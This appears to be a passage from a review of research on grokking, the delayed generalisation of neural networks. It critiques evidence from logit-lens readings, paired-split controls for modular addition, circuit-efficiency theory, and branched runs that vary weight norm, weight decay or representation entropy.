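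Suppose one new fact is that Barack's dentist is Olga, and the network has already learned where Olga was born. The sparsely supervised network could answer "Where was Barack's dentist born?" almost as soon as it had learned the new fact. When the new fact belonged in the second step, the network usually found the right bridge entity but gave the wrong answer. The fully supervised network showed the same pattern. The third network memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones, although its accuracy on the original test questions was comparable.

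This kind of transfer is a useful test of mechanism because it doesn't depend on the logit lens. Here it distinguishes the third network from the other two, which supports the claim that the third network's mechanism differs in some way, even if that network does represent the bridge.

The results also show limits to what the generalising circuit can do. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks could use new facts in the second step only after another long delay or with much more training data on those facts. A network that had learned a general rule for combining facts should be able to use a new fact in either step, particularly if its layers share one store of facts. Ye and colleagues found a related limit in transformers without shared weights. When they removed a fact from the second step of every training question, the network failed on new questions that needed it there, even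 if it had used the same fact in the first step during training.

Two networks that transfer similarly may not have started with the same mechanism, because training on new facts changes the weights and could make different mechanisms similar. Matching transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than different transfer would be of different mechanisms. The comparison also rests on learning curves, and He and colleagues do not mention repeating the runs with other seeds. Seeds can matter a lot in this kind of network. When Kohli and colleagues trained one of their models five times with a standard initialisation, only some runs could use extra passes through the layers to solve longer chains.

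### Whether the slow and fast networks are equivalent

The sparsely and fully supervised networks differ in both their data and how long they trained, so if they had turned out differently, researchers couldn't have told which factor was responsible. This is less of a problem because the two regimes seem to lead to the same result, but the comparison still can't isolate the effect of the delay. For that, researchers would need to keep the questions fixed and change the timing some other way, for example through weight decay. They could also continue the fully supervised run to 1 million steps to see whether its mechanism keeps changing after its accuracy has levelled off.

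Training data can affect this kind of circuit. *Grokking in the Wild* reports that adding synthetic facts to real-world training data strengthened the circuits for multi-step reasoning, even when some of the facts were false. He and colleagues' third condition also suggests this, since leaving out one type of question was enough to change how the network handled new facts.

The larger weakness is that the lens often recovered the bridge entity well before the network could use it. Ye and colleagues measured the recovery rate at layer 5 of an eight-layer transformer. For ordinary facts, the rate was already 92.1% while the network was memorising, and it rose to 98.8% once the network could answer new questions. For held-out facts, it was 81.3% when the network could not yet use them in two-step questions.

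This is because a standard language model reads from left to right, so its state at "wife" is the same whether or not "birth year" follows. Training on the single fact teaches the model to produce "Michelle" at that position, and the lens will tend to detect that name there even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also used the lens to find the bridge entity at layer 5, but treated its role in the reasoning as a conjecture at that point. The equivalence claim by He and colleagues needs similar caution, because their sparsely supervised network spent about 200,000 steps learning to recover the bridge entity before it could reliably use it.

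### The intervention that would settle it

Ye and colleagues describe a suitable test, an interchange intervention they call cross-query semantic patching. A researcher runs the network on "Barack, wife, birth year" and saves the state at "wife", then inserts that state at "boss" while the network processes "Anna, boss, home town". If the state represents Michelle and the network uses it, the answer should be Michelle's home town.

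This differs from the answers to both original questions, so the network can't produce it by copying a memorised answer along with the state. Ye and colleagues counted a swap as successful only if the output exactly matched the prediction. In their transformers, swaps succeeded mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, and almost never during memorisation. The test therefore distinguished stages of training that the lens could not.

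To test the equivalence claim, researchers would run the swaps on all three of He and colleagues' networks, using held-out facts and checkpoints matched on accuracy. They would have to try every layer and position, because different networks may store the bridge entity in different places. If the swaps worked equally well in the sparsely and fully supervised networks, both would be using the bridge entity to look up the second fact, which would make the claim of a common algorithm much stronger. If the swaps also worked in the third network, its bridge entity was present but unreadable, and the label "fake grokking" would be misleading. If they failed there at every location, even when researchers swapped several states together, the third network would probably have a different algorithm.

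Kohli and colleagues altered the first half of questions about held-out facts, then restored individual states to their original values and measured how far the right answer recovered. In a network with shared weights and sparse supervision, restoring the state at the position of the first relation affected the answer at every layer of the first pass. This suggests that such networks use the information at that position. But the test doesn't show that this information is the bridge entity, and there is no matching result for a fully supervised network.

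### Other architectures and larger models

He and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to transformers with shared weights, which they chose because standard transformers appear unable to combine two held-out facts however long they train. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that standard transformers can combine facts they otherwise could not if the training data also includes examples in which the input and the answer are the same entity, such as "Michelle" followed by "Michelle". Researchers could therefore repeat the three-way comparison without shared weights, although the extra examples would change the data again.

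The comparison may not be feasible in large language models until they can do the task reliably. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-step questions about birth years on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The best transformers scored about 50%, where guessing would give 33.3%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a synthetic population of 100,000 people. Its baseline models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about people held out from two-step training, but rarely combined two facts about them, even when they knew both facts separately.

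## A data split that prevents delayed generalisation

When a network generalises after a long delay, researchers often find another change at about the same time, such as a spike in the training loss or a new pattern in the weights. To learn whether this change is a sign of generalisation, they also need to look for it in a negative control, which is a network that trains for just as long but does not generalise. If the change appears there too, it may be an effect of long training, and it isn't enough to show that a network is learning the general rule.

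In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) built a control for modular addition by changing only which sums the network trained on. Two of the three signs they checked were equally present in the control, and the third was much weaker. It is less clear why the control failed to generalise. Its training data contained fewer distinct sums than usual, but other networks have generalised from even fewer, so the training settings probably matter too.

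### What makes a useful control

A control run in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) showed that a possible early warning couldn't predict a collapse in test accuracy. The paper followed networks long after they had generalised, until the collapse occurred. The possible warning was a dip in one indicator near the point of highest accuracy. A similar dip appeared in the control run, which used weight decay and where accuracy fell slightly and then levelled off instead of collapsing.

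A poorly chosen control can miss such problems, so a control should differ from the main run as little as possible. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) tested a measure of a network's internal representations on addition modulo 97. Changes in the raw measure correlated strongly with changes in validation accuracy (r = −0.80), but only because weight decay was shrinking the activations while the network generalised. After a correction for scale, the correlation fell to −0.33, which the paper does not count as a finding. The corrected measure showed no correlation in a control that never generalised. But this control had no weight decay, so the raw measure might also have shown no correlation there, and the artefact would have gone unnoticed.

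### Keeping mirrored sums together

The addition table modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. It lists 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 separately, although both equal 42. In the usual experiment, researchers assign each entry to training or validation at random, regardless of where they put the same sum in reverse order.

Tian and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer on a random half of the table. It reached 100% training accuracy around epoch 1,000 and generalised much later. They then made a new split that kept mirrored sums together, with 4,705 entries for training and 4,704 for validation. The architecture, optimiser and number of training examples stayed the same. They repeated the experiment with ten seeds and different splits, and validation accuracy remained low throughout. They call this result "anti-grokking", a term that *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* uses for the late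 loss of test accuracy.

The networks were trained for up to 150,000 epochs, with dropout but no weight decay. The training length and regularisation both matter for interpreting the result, because a network that has not generalised by the end of a run may still do so with more training.

### Three signs in the control

The first sign is the slingshot, a sudden spike in training loss. An earlier study that Tian and colleagues cite reported that grokking occurred almost exclusively near the onset of slingshots. The control had these spikes too, so they are not enough to predict grokking. They are not necessary either, since *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reports no slingshots in most of its experiments, which included many networks that grokked.

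The number of training examples also doesn't reliably indicate whether a model will generalise. With random splits and the same settings, Tian and colleagues saw no complete grokking at 40% of the table (about 3,760 sums), but clear grokking at 45% (about 4,230). The control trained on 4,705 sums, more than either, and did not generalise.

The third sign is the concentration of Fourier components. The Fourier circuit uses only a few frequencies, which should stand out in the weights connecting a network's neurons to the answer scores. They did in the grokked network. The control also had some frequencies stronger than others, but the concentration was much weaker. Tian and colleagues call the indicator misleading because it suggests slight progress where validation accuracy showed none, though it did distinguish the two networks. Their result counts against treating any unevenness between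 frequencies as evidence of generalisation, but leaves open whether a high enough concentration would be good evidence.

Random initial weights already have more power at some frequencies than others, so the control's weak concentration could be left over from initialisation, or it could be a Fourier circuit that has started to form. Two comparisons would help tell these apart: the same weights at the start of training, and the weights of a network trained on random labels, which can only memorise.

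Tian and colleagues also did not test restricted and excluded loss, the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues defined. Both need the key frequencies of a finished circuit, which a negative control does not have. Varma and colleagues avoid choosing frequencies by summing the contributions of all of them. However, they warn that their measure tends to overestimate the generalising circuit, because memorised and calculated answers look alike on training examples.

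Held-out sums would give a better test. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which adapts these losses to another task, treats a fall in restricted loss on test data as evidence that the rule-following part of the output has begun to support generalisation. If this loss stayed high in the control, the control's weak Fourier components would not be helping it add. If the loss fell, the control would contain a partial circuit that did not show up in validation accuracy.

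### Counting the sums that training covers

Suppose 12 + 30 is in the validation set. The paired split guarantees that 30 + 12 is not in the training set, whereas a random half split would put it there with probability 4,705/9,408, or almost exactly one half.

The two training sets therefore cover different numbers of unordered sums, where 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 count as one. A random half split leaves out both versions of a sum with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so training covers about 75% of unordered sums. The paired split covers 50%. The table has 4,753 unordered sums, counting the 97 doubles such as 5 + 5, so the random split covers about 3,540 and the paired split about 2,380.

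Ignoring the doubles, the general formulas are:

random split with training fraction p: coverage = 1 − (1 − p)²
half split with a share s of mirrored pairs kept together: coverage = 1 − s/2

Tian and colleagues varied both p and s:

| Split | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half, all pairs together | 50% | Validation accuracy stays low |
| Half, 70% of pairs together | 65% | No complete grokking |
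| Half, 60% of pairs together | 70% | Clear grokking |
| Random 40% | 64% | No complete grokking |
| Random 45% | 70% | Clear grokking |
| Random half | 75% | Clear grokking |

In both series, grokking returns between roughly 65% and 70% coverage. The paper gives 68.0% for the third row, but the pattern of its other values implies 69.8%. Tian and colleagues conclude that coverage is a better guide to the information in a training set than the number of examples. The agreement between the two series supports this conclusion, since they change coverage in different ways.

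By the first formula, the paired split has the same coverage as a random split with p = 1 − √0.5, or about 29% of the table. Even 40% was too little with these settings, so if coverage is what matters, we would expect the control to fail, as it did. A paired split with 70% of the table in training should then grok. Tian and colleagues report no such run, which would be a stronger test because it would keep every pair together.

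In a related comparison across tasks, Power and colleagues found that operations that give the same answer in either order tended to need less data than similar operations that don't. They suspected this depends partly on the architecture, because a transformer can learn to ignore the order of its inputs.

### Other explanations for the failure

The symmetry of the paired split could prevent generalisation. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied kernel machines, which predict by comparing new inputs with training examples. They trained one on every sum modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, and it got all the doubles wrong. Moving one random sum from training to test raised accuracy to 98%, but moving sums in mirrored pairs did not help. Poor coverage cannot explain the initial failure, because the machine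 did better with less training data.

Exact symmetry is unlikely to be the main cause in the transformers, though. When Tian and colleagues kept 70% of the pairs together, they separated about 1,400 pairs, and the networks still did not fully grok. The networks also did not fully grok with a random 40% split, which had no such symmetry. Tomàs and colleagues found that a second type of kernel needed more asymmetry, but moving 200 of its 3,660 training sums was enough to reach 91%.

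The paired split also makes the validation set harder. A network that memorised its training sums and learned only that a + b = b + a would answer about half of the held-out sums correctly under a random split, but would do no better than chance under the paired split. This can't account for the whole difference, because the network with the random split reached almost 99%, so it must also have solved sums whose mirror image was not in training. But under a random split, the early part of a rise in validation accuracy could come from learning commutativity alone. To check for this, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured accuracy separately on held-out sums without a mirror image in training.

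Learning commutativity also takes time. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that, under standard training, a network does not answer a + b and b + a consistently on its training data until it groks. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes learning such symmetries as a separate stage, after memorisation and before internal representations become organised. So early in training, a network that has seen 12 + 30 may still gain new information from 30 + 12. Coverage measures what a network could infer once it has learned that order doesn't matter.

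Researchers could remove this complication by penalising the model for giving different answers to a + b and b + a. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* found that doing so made training faster. With this penalty, a paired half split and a random 29% split should give very similar results.

The training settings are a more serious concern. In an earlier experiment, *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed one of each pair of mirrored sums from the table modulo 53. Training on half of the remaining sums gives about 50% coverage, and no held-out sum has its mirror image in training, as in the paired split. Test accuracy still rose to 85% late in training, though the network had a different architecture. With the same split modulo 75, accuracy was higher but below 100%. So 50% coverage does not always prevent delayed generalisation, and coverage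 is not the only factor, because a larger table helped at the same coverage.

Transformers can also generalise with less coverage. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained one-block transformers on a random 20% of the table modulo 113, which covers about 36% of unordered sums. With their modified training rule, all ten runs met a criterion that included accuracy on sums whose mirror image was not in the training set. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* uses a set-up closer to that of Tian and colleagues, with a two-layer transformer trained on a random 40% of the table modulo 97. Its runs with a weight decay of 1 generalised, but the control without weight decay did not. The 65–70% threshold is therefore probably specific to Tian and colleagues' recipe and does not apply to modular addition in general.

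### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

To explain why the amount of data matters, Varma and colleagues propose that a network that groks contains two families of circuits. Memorising circuits form quickly but fail on new data, while generalising circuits form slowly and work on both training data and new data. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers, weight decay strengthens it at the expense of the memorising circuit.

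To show how efficiency affects the outcome, they analyse a simplified network that adds up the outputs of several circuits. Circuit i has strength wᵢ, and Pᵢ is the size of the weights it needs at strength 1. If all the circuits give the same answers on the training data, the network minimises

training loss (which depends only on Σ wᵢ) + (α/2)·Σ (wᵢ^(1/κ)·Pᵢ)²

where α is the strength of weight decay and κ describes how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights. For κ below 2, the best strengths satisfy

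wᵢ ∝ Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ))

In one simulation, κ = 1.2 and the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large as the generalising circuit. At the optimum, a circuit's strength is proportional to the size of the weights it needs raised to the power −3, so the generalising circuit is 2³ = 8 times as strong. For κ of 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit survives.

As in Wang and colleagues' account of two-step questions, a memorising circuit has more to store as the dataset grows, so it should become less efficient, while a generalising circuit should not. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels with networks whose output came almost entirely from the Fourier circuit. The two kinds of circuit are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, below which weight decay favours memorisation.

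This led to two predictions, one of which was ungrokking, where a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table modulo 113, then continued training on smaller subsets. Once the subset was small enough, test accuracy dropped sharply to nearly zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect the subset size at which this happened.

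The other prediction, semi-grokking, is a delayed rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allows for this but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six ended in this state, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

Varma and colleagues also found that the critical size depends on a network's starting weights. Networks that started from a generalising solution kept about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 sums, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000. They call the concept of a critical size oversimplified, because initialisation and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

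### Whether circuit efficiency predicts the control

If the critical size refers to the number of training examples, the theory predicts the wrong result. The paired split has 4,705 sums, and Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size somewhat below 1,500 for a larger table.

The theory works better if it is based on the number of answers a network has to memorise. Varma and colleagues mention in a footnote that some memorising circuits give the same answer to a + b and b + a. They say this doesn't matter for their analyses, but it would matter here, because such a circuit has to store about 3,540 answers under the random split and only about 2,380 under the paired split, a third fewer. The paired split therefore makes memorisation easier, which should favour memorisation over the general rule.

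This effect is probably too small to explain the result. One of Varma and colleagues' networks trained on 1,532 random sums modulo 113, which contain roughly 1,440 distinct unordered sums. It reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and 100% after about 18 million. The paired split contains far more distinct sums from a smaller table, so the theory suggests that it too should eventually lead to generalisation. But Varma and colleagues trained for over a hundred times as long and used weight decay, which their explanation relies on. They acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete for networks trained without weight decay. Tian and colleagues' result is therefore neither a successful prediction of the theory nor a clear counterexample.

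Repeating the paired split with weight decay and a much longer budget would be more informative, because circuit efficiency predicts that the networks would eventually grok, while Tian and colleagues' account predicts that they would not. Their account attributes grokking to a mismatch between the weight settings with low training loss and those with low validation loss. It also requires the training data to contain enough information for the task, and in their account this depends on the data and the task, not on weight decay. If the networks did grok, the original runs would be a control only for the first 150,000 epochs, and their weak Fourier components might be an early stage of the circuit.

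Researchers could also borrow the method behind ungrokking by taking a network that has generalised from a random split and continuing to train it on the paired split. If the network kept its accuracy, the general solution would be stable under the paired split, and the original networks' difficulty would be in reaching it. If the network lost its accuracy, training on the paired split would favour memorisation even in a network that already had the Fourier circuit.

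## Branched training runs that test what causes the delay

Tian and colleagues' control was trained on different data from the start, so it shared no training history with the networks that generalised. A branched run allows a closer comparison. Researchers train a network to a checkpoint, copy it, change one factor in one copy, and continue training both. Because the copies are identical until then, any later difference must come from the change.

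Researchers have used this method, or something close to it, to find out what controls how long a network takes to generalise. The clearest result is that keeping the overall size of the weights large delays generalisation but does not prevent it, although in a shorter experiment it would have appeared to prevent it.

### Copying a checkpoint

Suppose a network has fitted its training data by step 2,000, and we want to know how strongly weight decay affects when it generalises. We save the checkpoint and continue training from it twice, once with the usual decay and once with half as much. If the first copy generalises at step 10,000 and the second at step 18,000, halving the decay from step 2,000 onwards delayed generalisation by 8,000 steps in this network.

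Comparing two separately trained networks would be much noisier than comparing branches of the same run. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained five networks on modular addition with the same settings but different seeds. The networks generalised after 9,200 to 26,500 steps, so a difference of 8,000 steps between two of them could come from the seed alone.

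The copy has to include the weights, any running averages of recent gradients that the optimiser keeps, and the random state that determines the order of the examples. If one copy loses the averages or the random state, the two continuations differ in more than the factor being tested. If the run is exactly reproducible, researchers can also do without a saved checkpoint by repeating the run from the same seed and changing the factor at a chosen step.

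The choice of checkpoint also affects the outcome. Barez and colleagues, who call the method a forked-run experiment, describe a study that restarted training from different checkpoints with different random noise. Copies made early in training could reach very different solutions, while later copies tended to reach closely related ones. Researchers can also branch after a network has generalised, as in the next section, where they replace the learning rule.

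When branched runs differ, researchers can attribute the difference to the change they made, but not to any particular effect of that change. Reducing weight decay, for example, leaves a network with larger weights but may have other effects. To find out whether the size of the weights causes the difference, researchers have to control that size directly.

### Holding the weights at a fixed size

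*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes an experiment that does this. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Its norm rose while it memorised the training data, then fell under weight decay. The network generalised (reached 90% test accuracy) when the norm was about 54.6. What they call the critical norm varied by only 1–2% when they changed the amount of training data.

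Such a consistent value could be a threshold that the network has to reach, or it could just be where the norm usually is by the time the network generalises. To find out, the researchers picked a point after memorisation and before generalisation. From then on, they rescaled all the weights after every step so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple ρ of the critical norm. For each seed, every version had the same initial weights, data split and earlier trajectory. They used 16 seeds and trained for up to 30,000 steps, with these results at the standard learning rate:

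| ρ | Weight norm | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

Networks generalised at every norm, so the critical norm is not a threshold. From ρ = 0.85 to 1.25, the time to generalise grew exponentially:

T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.6

Raising the norm by another 10% of its critical value roughly doubles the time, since e^0.76 ≈ 2.1. At ρ = 1.30 the networks took less time than this formula predicts.

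The networks held at ρ = 1.00 went through the same constant rescaling and generalised at about the usual time, which suggests that the rescaling itself did not cause the delay. The effect depended on holding the norm in place. When the researchers rescaled the weights once and then let training continue normally, the norm drifted back and the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. Increasing the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm, while varying the norm across the range in the table changed it by a factor of 19.

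It is less clear that the norm has an effect beyond that of weight decay. According to the paper, no setting of weight decay produces the slow, high-norm networks in the last two rows of the table, but this comparison included only decays of 1 or more. In another experiment, networks with a decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same as at ρ = 1.15. Weaker weight decay might therefore produce some of the same delay.

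The experiment also casts doubt on the weight multiplier that Manning-Coe and colleagues used to switch the delay on and off. When the researchers started this network with smaller weights and then trained it normally, the weight norm returned towards its critical value and the network generalised no sooner. *Omnigrok* removed most of the delay in a transformer by starting with smaller weights and then holding their size constant, so that second step may have been essential.

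The norm has this strong effect only in networks where the size of the weights determines the size of the output. Many transformers include layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size and so makes the size of most weights irrelevant. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation, holding one group of weights above its usual norm delayed generalisation by at most a factor of about two. Without layer normalisation, holding the total norm 15% above its critical value raised the median from 6,608 to 73,966 steps.

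### When a delay looks like prevention

At the standard learning rate, none of the networks held at ρ = 1.30 generalised within 20,000 steps. The researchers had used that budget in an earlier report and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks generalised. When the researchers then repeated the condition with 12 seeds and a budget of 160,000 steps, all 12 networks generalised, the slowest before step 47,000.

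The same thing happened with the transformer without layer normalisation. At ρ = 1.15 it seemed stuck after 30,000 steps, but it needed about 74,000.

If a run ends without generalising, recording it as "never" therefore overstates the evidence, and leaving it out of the average makes the delay look too short. The section on study design describes statistics for such runs. The 160,000-step budget was more convincing because it was over three times as long as the slowest run needed to generalise.

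The same mistake could make a mechanism look regime-specific. If a researcher compared networks held at ρ = 1.00 and ρ = 1.30, using the standard learning rate and stopping at step 20,000, only the first group would have generalised. If only that group also had a finished Fourier circuit, the researcher might conclude that a high norm prevents the circuit from forming.

Training budgets also limit what other intervention studies can show. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) studies two language-like tasks: translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. During training, the weights moved mostly along a few directions. Xu reports that suppressing updates at right angles to these directions "delays or prevents" generalisation, and concludes that the updates are necessary. Only prevention would support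 that conclusion, because a delay shows only that the updates help. On the command task, networks with the lowest learning rate took about 115,000 steps to generalise without any intervention. Their budget was 200,000 steps, so an intervention that only doubled the time to generalise would look like prevention.

### Mixing the representations

Truong and colleagues argue that the delay depends mainly on how a network's internal representations are spread out, and not on the weight norm. For each input, the network's last internal layer produces a list of 128 numbers, which is a point in a 128-dimensional space. Some directions in this space account for more of the variation between inputs than others. If p_k is the share of the variance along the k-th principal direction, the normalised spectral entropy is

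H = −Σ p_k ln(p_k) / ln(128)

H is 1 if the variance is spread equally over all 128 directions and 0 if it all lies along one. If the variance is spread equally over m directions, H = ln(m)/ln(128). In networks learning addition modulo 97, H started at about 0.78, which corresponds to 44 equal directions. It had fallen to about 0.61, which corresponds to 19, by the time the networks generalised.

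We would expect entropy to fall as a Fourier circuit forms, because the circuit needs only a few directions for each of its frequencies. Before the networks generalised, the correlation between entropy and a measure of Fourier structure averaged −0.82. The fall in entropy may therefore be a sign that the circuit is forming, rather than a separate cause of generalisation. The researchers say they could not design a clean experiment to separate entropy from the circuit's formation.

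In all ten baseline runs, entropy dropped markedly before the network generalised, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. The reported threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation. Individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalised before their entropy fell to 0.609, which contradicts the researchers' report that every run fell below the threshold first.

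To test whether the fall in entropy matters, the researchers tried to prevent it. At every training step, they mixed each example's representation z_i with that of another example in the batch, z_j:

z_i′ = 0.9·z_i + 0.1·z_j

Mixing raised the average time to generalise from 14,360 to 19,420 steps, with ten networks in each group (p = 0.044). It might also have changed the weight norm, so a norm-matched control kept the mixing but rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the baseline networks. Of 30 such networks, 28 generalised within the budget of 50,000 steps, after 22,664 steps on average. The difference from the ten baseline networks was much clearer (p = 0.00005). Counting the other two networks at 50,000 steps, the least they could have needed, raises the average to about 24,500.

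The researchers applied the mixing at every step, so the mixed and baseline networks shared no training history and were not branched from a common run.

Mixing also probably doesn't act directly on entropy. If the examples in a batch are in random order, z_i and z_j are nearly independent. Mixing then multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the shares p_k and the entropy unchanged. Its direct effect is to contaminate each example with information about another example, which usually has a different answer. This could slow learning in many ways, and a slower fall in entropy might be one result.

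Truong and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that mixing may also affect the gradients, the optimiser's running averages or the attention layer, and that they did not rule this out, so they call their evidence "interventional", where earlier versions of the paper said "causal". They changed something during training and saw a delay, but they can't show that the entropy caused it. They say a fully causal claim would require varying the entropy at random while controlling everything else about training. The more cautious word fits the evidence, but one proposition in the paper still calls entropy collapse "the primary causal driver of generalisation".

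Low entropy is not enough for generalisation either. When the researchers trained a simple network without attention on addition modulo 41, its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They suggest that such networks lack the right bias for learning Fourier features. However, the weight-norm study trained networks of the same general type on the same task, and all of them generalised, so the failure probably has more to do with the particular settings than with the type of network.

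### Whether both accounts of the norm can be right

The two papers share three authors but disagree about what causes the delay in grokking. One concludes that the weight norm is the dominant control on grokking time, and the other attributes the delay to entropy rather than the norm.

The two experiments' measurements are compatible, because a high norm and mixing could both delay generalisation. The norm-matched control shows that mixing delays generalisation even when the norm follows its usual course. It doesn't show that the norm has no effect, because the researchers never changed the norm alone. The weight-norm experiment changed the norm but didn't measure entropy.

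The entropy study provides weak evidence that the norm matters. If the norm had no effect, restoring it to baseline should have left the delay from mixing unchanged, but the networks with the restored norm took about 3,200 steps longer than those with mixing alone. This difference could be chance, since times vary so much between seeds, but it doesn't support the idea that the norm is irrelevant.

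The norm may also play different roles in the two set-ups. In the weight-norm study's main network, it peaked early and then fell until the network generalised, whereas in the entropy study's transformer it rose and then levelled off.

To test whether the two accounts are connected, researchers could use a branched run to hold the norm 15% above its critical value after memorisation and track the entropy. If both the drop in entropy and generalisation came later than usual, the high norm might be delaying generalisation by slowing the concentration of the representations. If the entropy fell on time but the network still generalised late, the norm would have to be delaying generalisation in some other way.

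### Thirty runs out of a thousand

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* used branched runs on a much larger scale, with 239,260 branches from 70 original runs. The researchers saved the complete training state every 25 epochs between memorisation and generalisation, and started ten branches from each saved state. In each branch, they raised or lowered the weight decay by a different amount for 500 epochs and then restored it.

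In the main task, the network must determine whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. One example run reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Changing weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted this time unpredictably. From about epoch 5,500, increasing weight decay consistently made the network generalise earlier and decreasing it made the network generalise later, with larger changes having larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared. Across the 30 runs of this task, the average weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for most of the plateau, so the norm alone can't be used to tell how far a network has progressed.

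The researchers also checked whether a branch reached a different solution from the original run by measuring the test loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss often rose sharply along this line when weight decay was changed early, but hardly rose when it was changed late. This suggests that late changes affect when the network generalises but not which kind of solution it finds. It does not prove this, because two networks can be connected by a line of low loss and still have different mechanisms, as Barez and colleagues point out.

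The way the researchers chose their runs limits these conclusions. They trained 1,000 networks on the main task for 10,000 epochs, and 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Of these, 105 also had a delay of at least 5,000 epochs and a quick rise in accuracy. The researchers used the first 30 in order of seed, so they could not pick the runs with the clearest results. Selecting runs was reasonable because they needed a long plateau to make the changes during.

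Still, the results describe only about one in ten networks trained with this recipe. The researchers excluded 72 networks that generalised with a shorter delay or a slower rise, so the study can't show how grokking differs from steadier learning on this task. They also excluded the 823 that did not reach 95%, which might have served as negative controls. Some of these may just have needed more time, because they stopped the original runs at epoch 10,000 but let the branches continue to epoch 40,000.

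Selecting runs by outcome can also bias the comparison between a run and its branches. Each original run is one of the few that generalised within 10,000 epochs. If a small change early in training alters the rest of the run unpredictably, the branch will be more like a typical run from the original 1,000, most of which did not generalise in time. Early branches will then tend to look delayed whether the researchers raised or lowered the weight decay. To measure this bias, they could add branches with a tiny random change to the weights and no change in weight decay.

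This bias can't easily explain why later branches fall into order by the size of the change. Nearly all networks grokked clearly on the modular addition task, so the researchers used seeds 1 to 16 without selection. They found the same ordering there, and it was especially consistent from seed to seed.

### Changing when syntactic attention forms

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Chen and colleagues, also intervened on the formation of a mechanism, in masked language models, which learn by filling in words hidden from a text. Early in training, some attention heads begin to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers tracked this by scoring how well the attention patterns match a sentence's grammatical structure.

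The change came in two stages. First the score rose abruptly and levelled off. The loss kept falling steeply, and the model then improved on grammatical tests. Both transitions remained when the researchers used continuous measures, so they were not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

The attention patterns and the grammatical ability could both depend on something else the model learned earlier, so this order of events does not show that the patterns lead to the ability. The researchers therefore suppressed the patterns during training, and Barez and colleagues report that the grammatical ability appeared later than in normal training. Ablating the heads in a finished model would have shown only whether the model still uses them.

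Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say the result shows that syntactic structure precipitates the learning of grammatical rules. That is reasonable if it means that the structure normally helps the rules appear when they do. But a model may eventually learn the rules another way, so a delay doesn't show that it needs the structure. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes syntactic attention as one of several competing strategies, so suppressing it might help the others develop. The suppression could also slow learning in general. Researchers could check this by suppressing an unrelated attention pattern equally strongly and seeing whether grammatical ability appears just as late.

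An intervention that helps a mechanism form avoids this last problem, because almost any disruption to training can delay an ability but is much less likely to make one appear early. Barez and colleagues describe such an intervention for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same item earlier in the text. These heads normally depend on another head in an earlier layer. Researchers built that head's contribution into the architecture, so that a single layer was enough. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner.

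## Changing the learning rule while the learned algorithm stays the same

The branched runs in the previous section mostly changed when a network generalised. The way a network learns from its errors can also change the size of its final circuit. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks on addition modulo 31 that differed only in how the learning signal was spread over the neurons of one layer. One network in each pair relied on about 60% of those neurons and the other on nearly all of them, yet both seem to use the Fourier algorithm.

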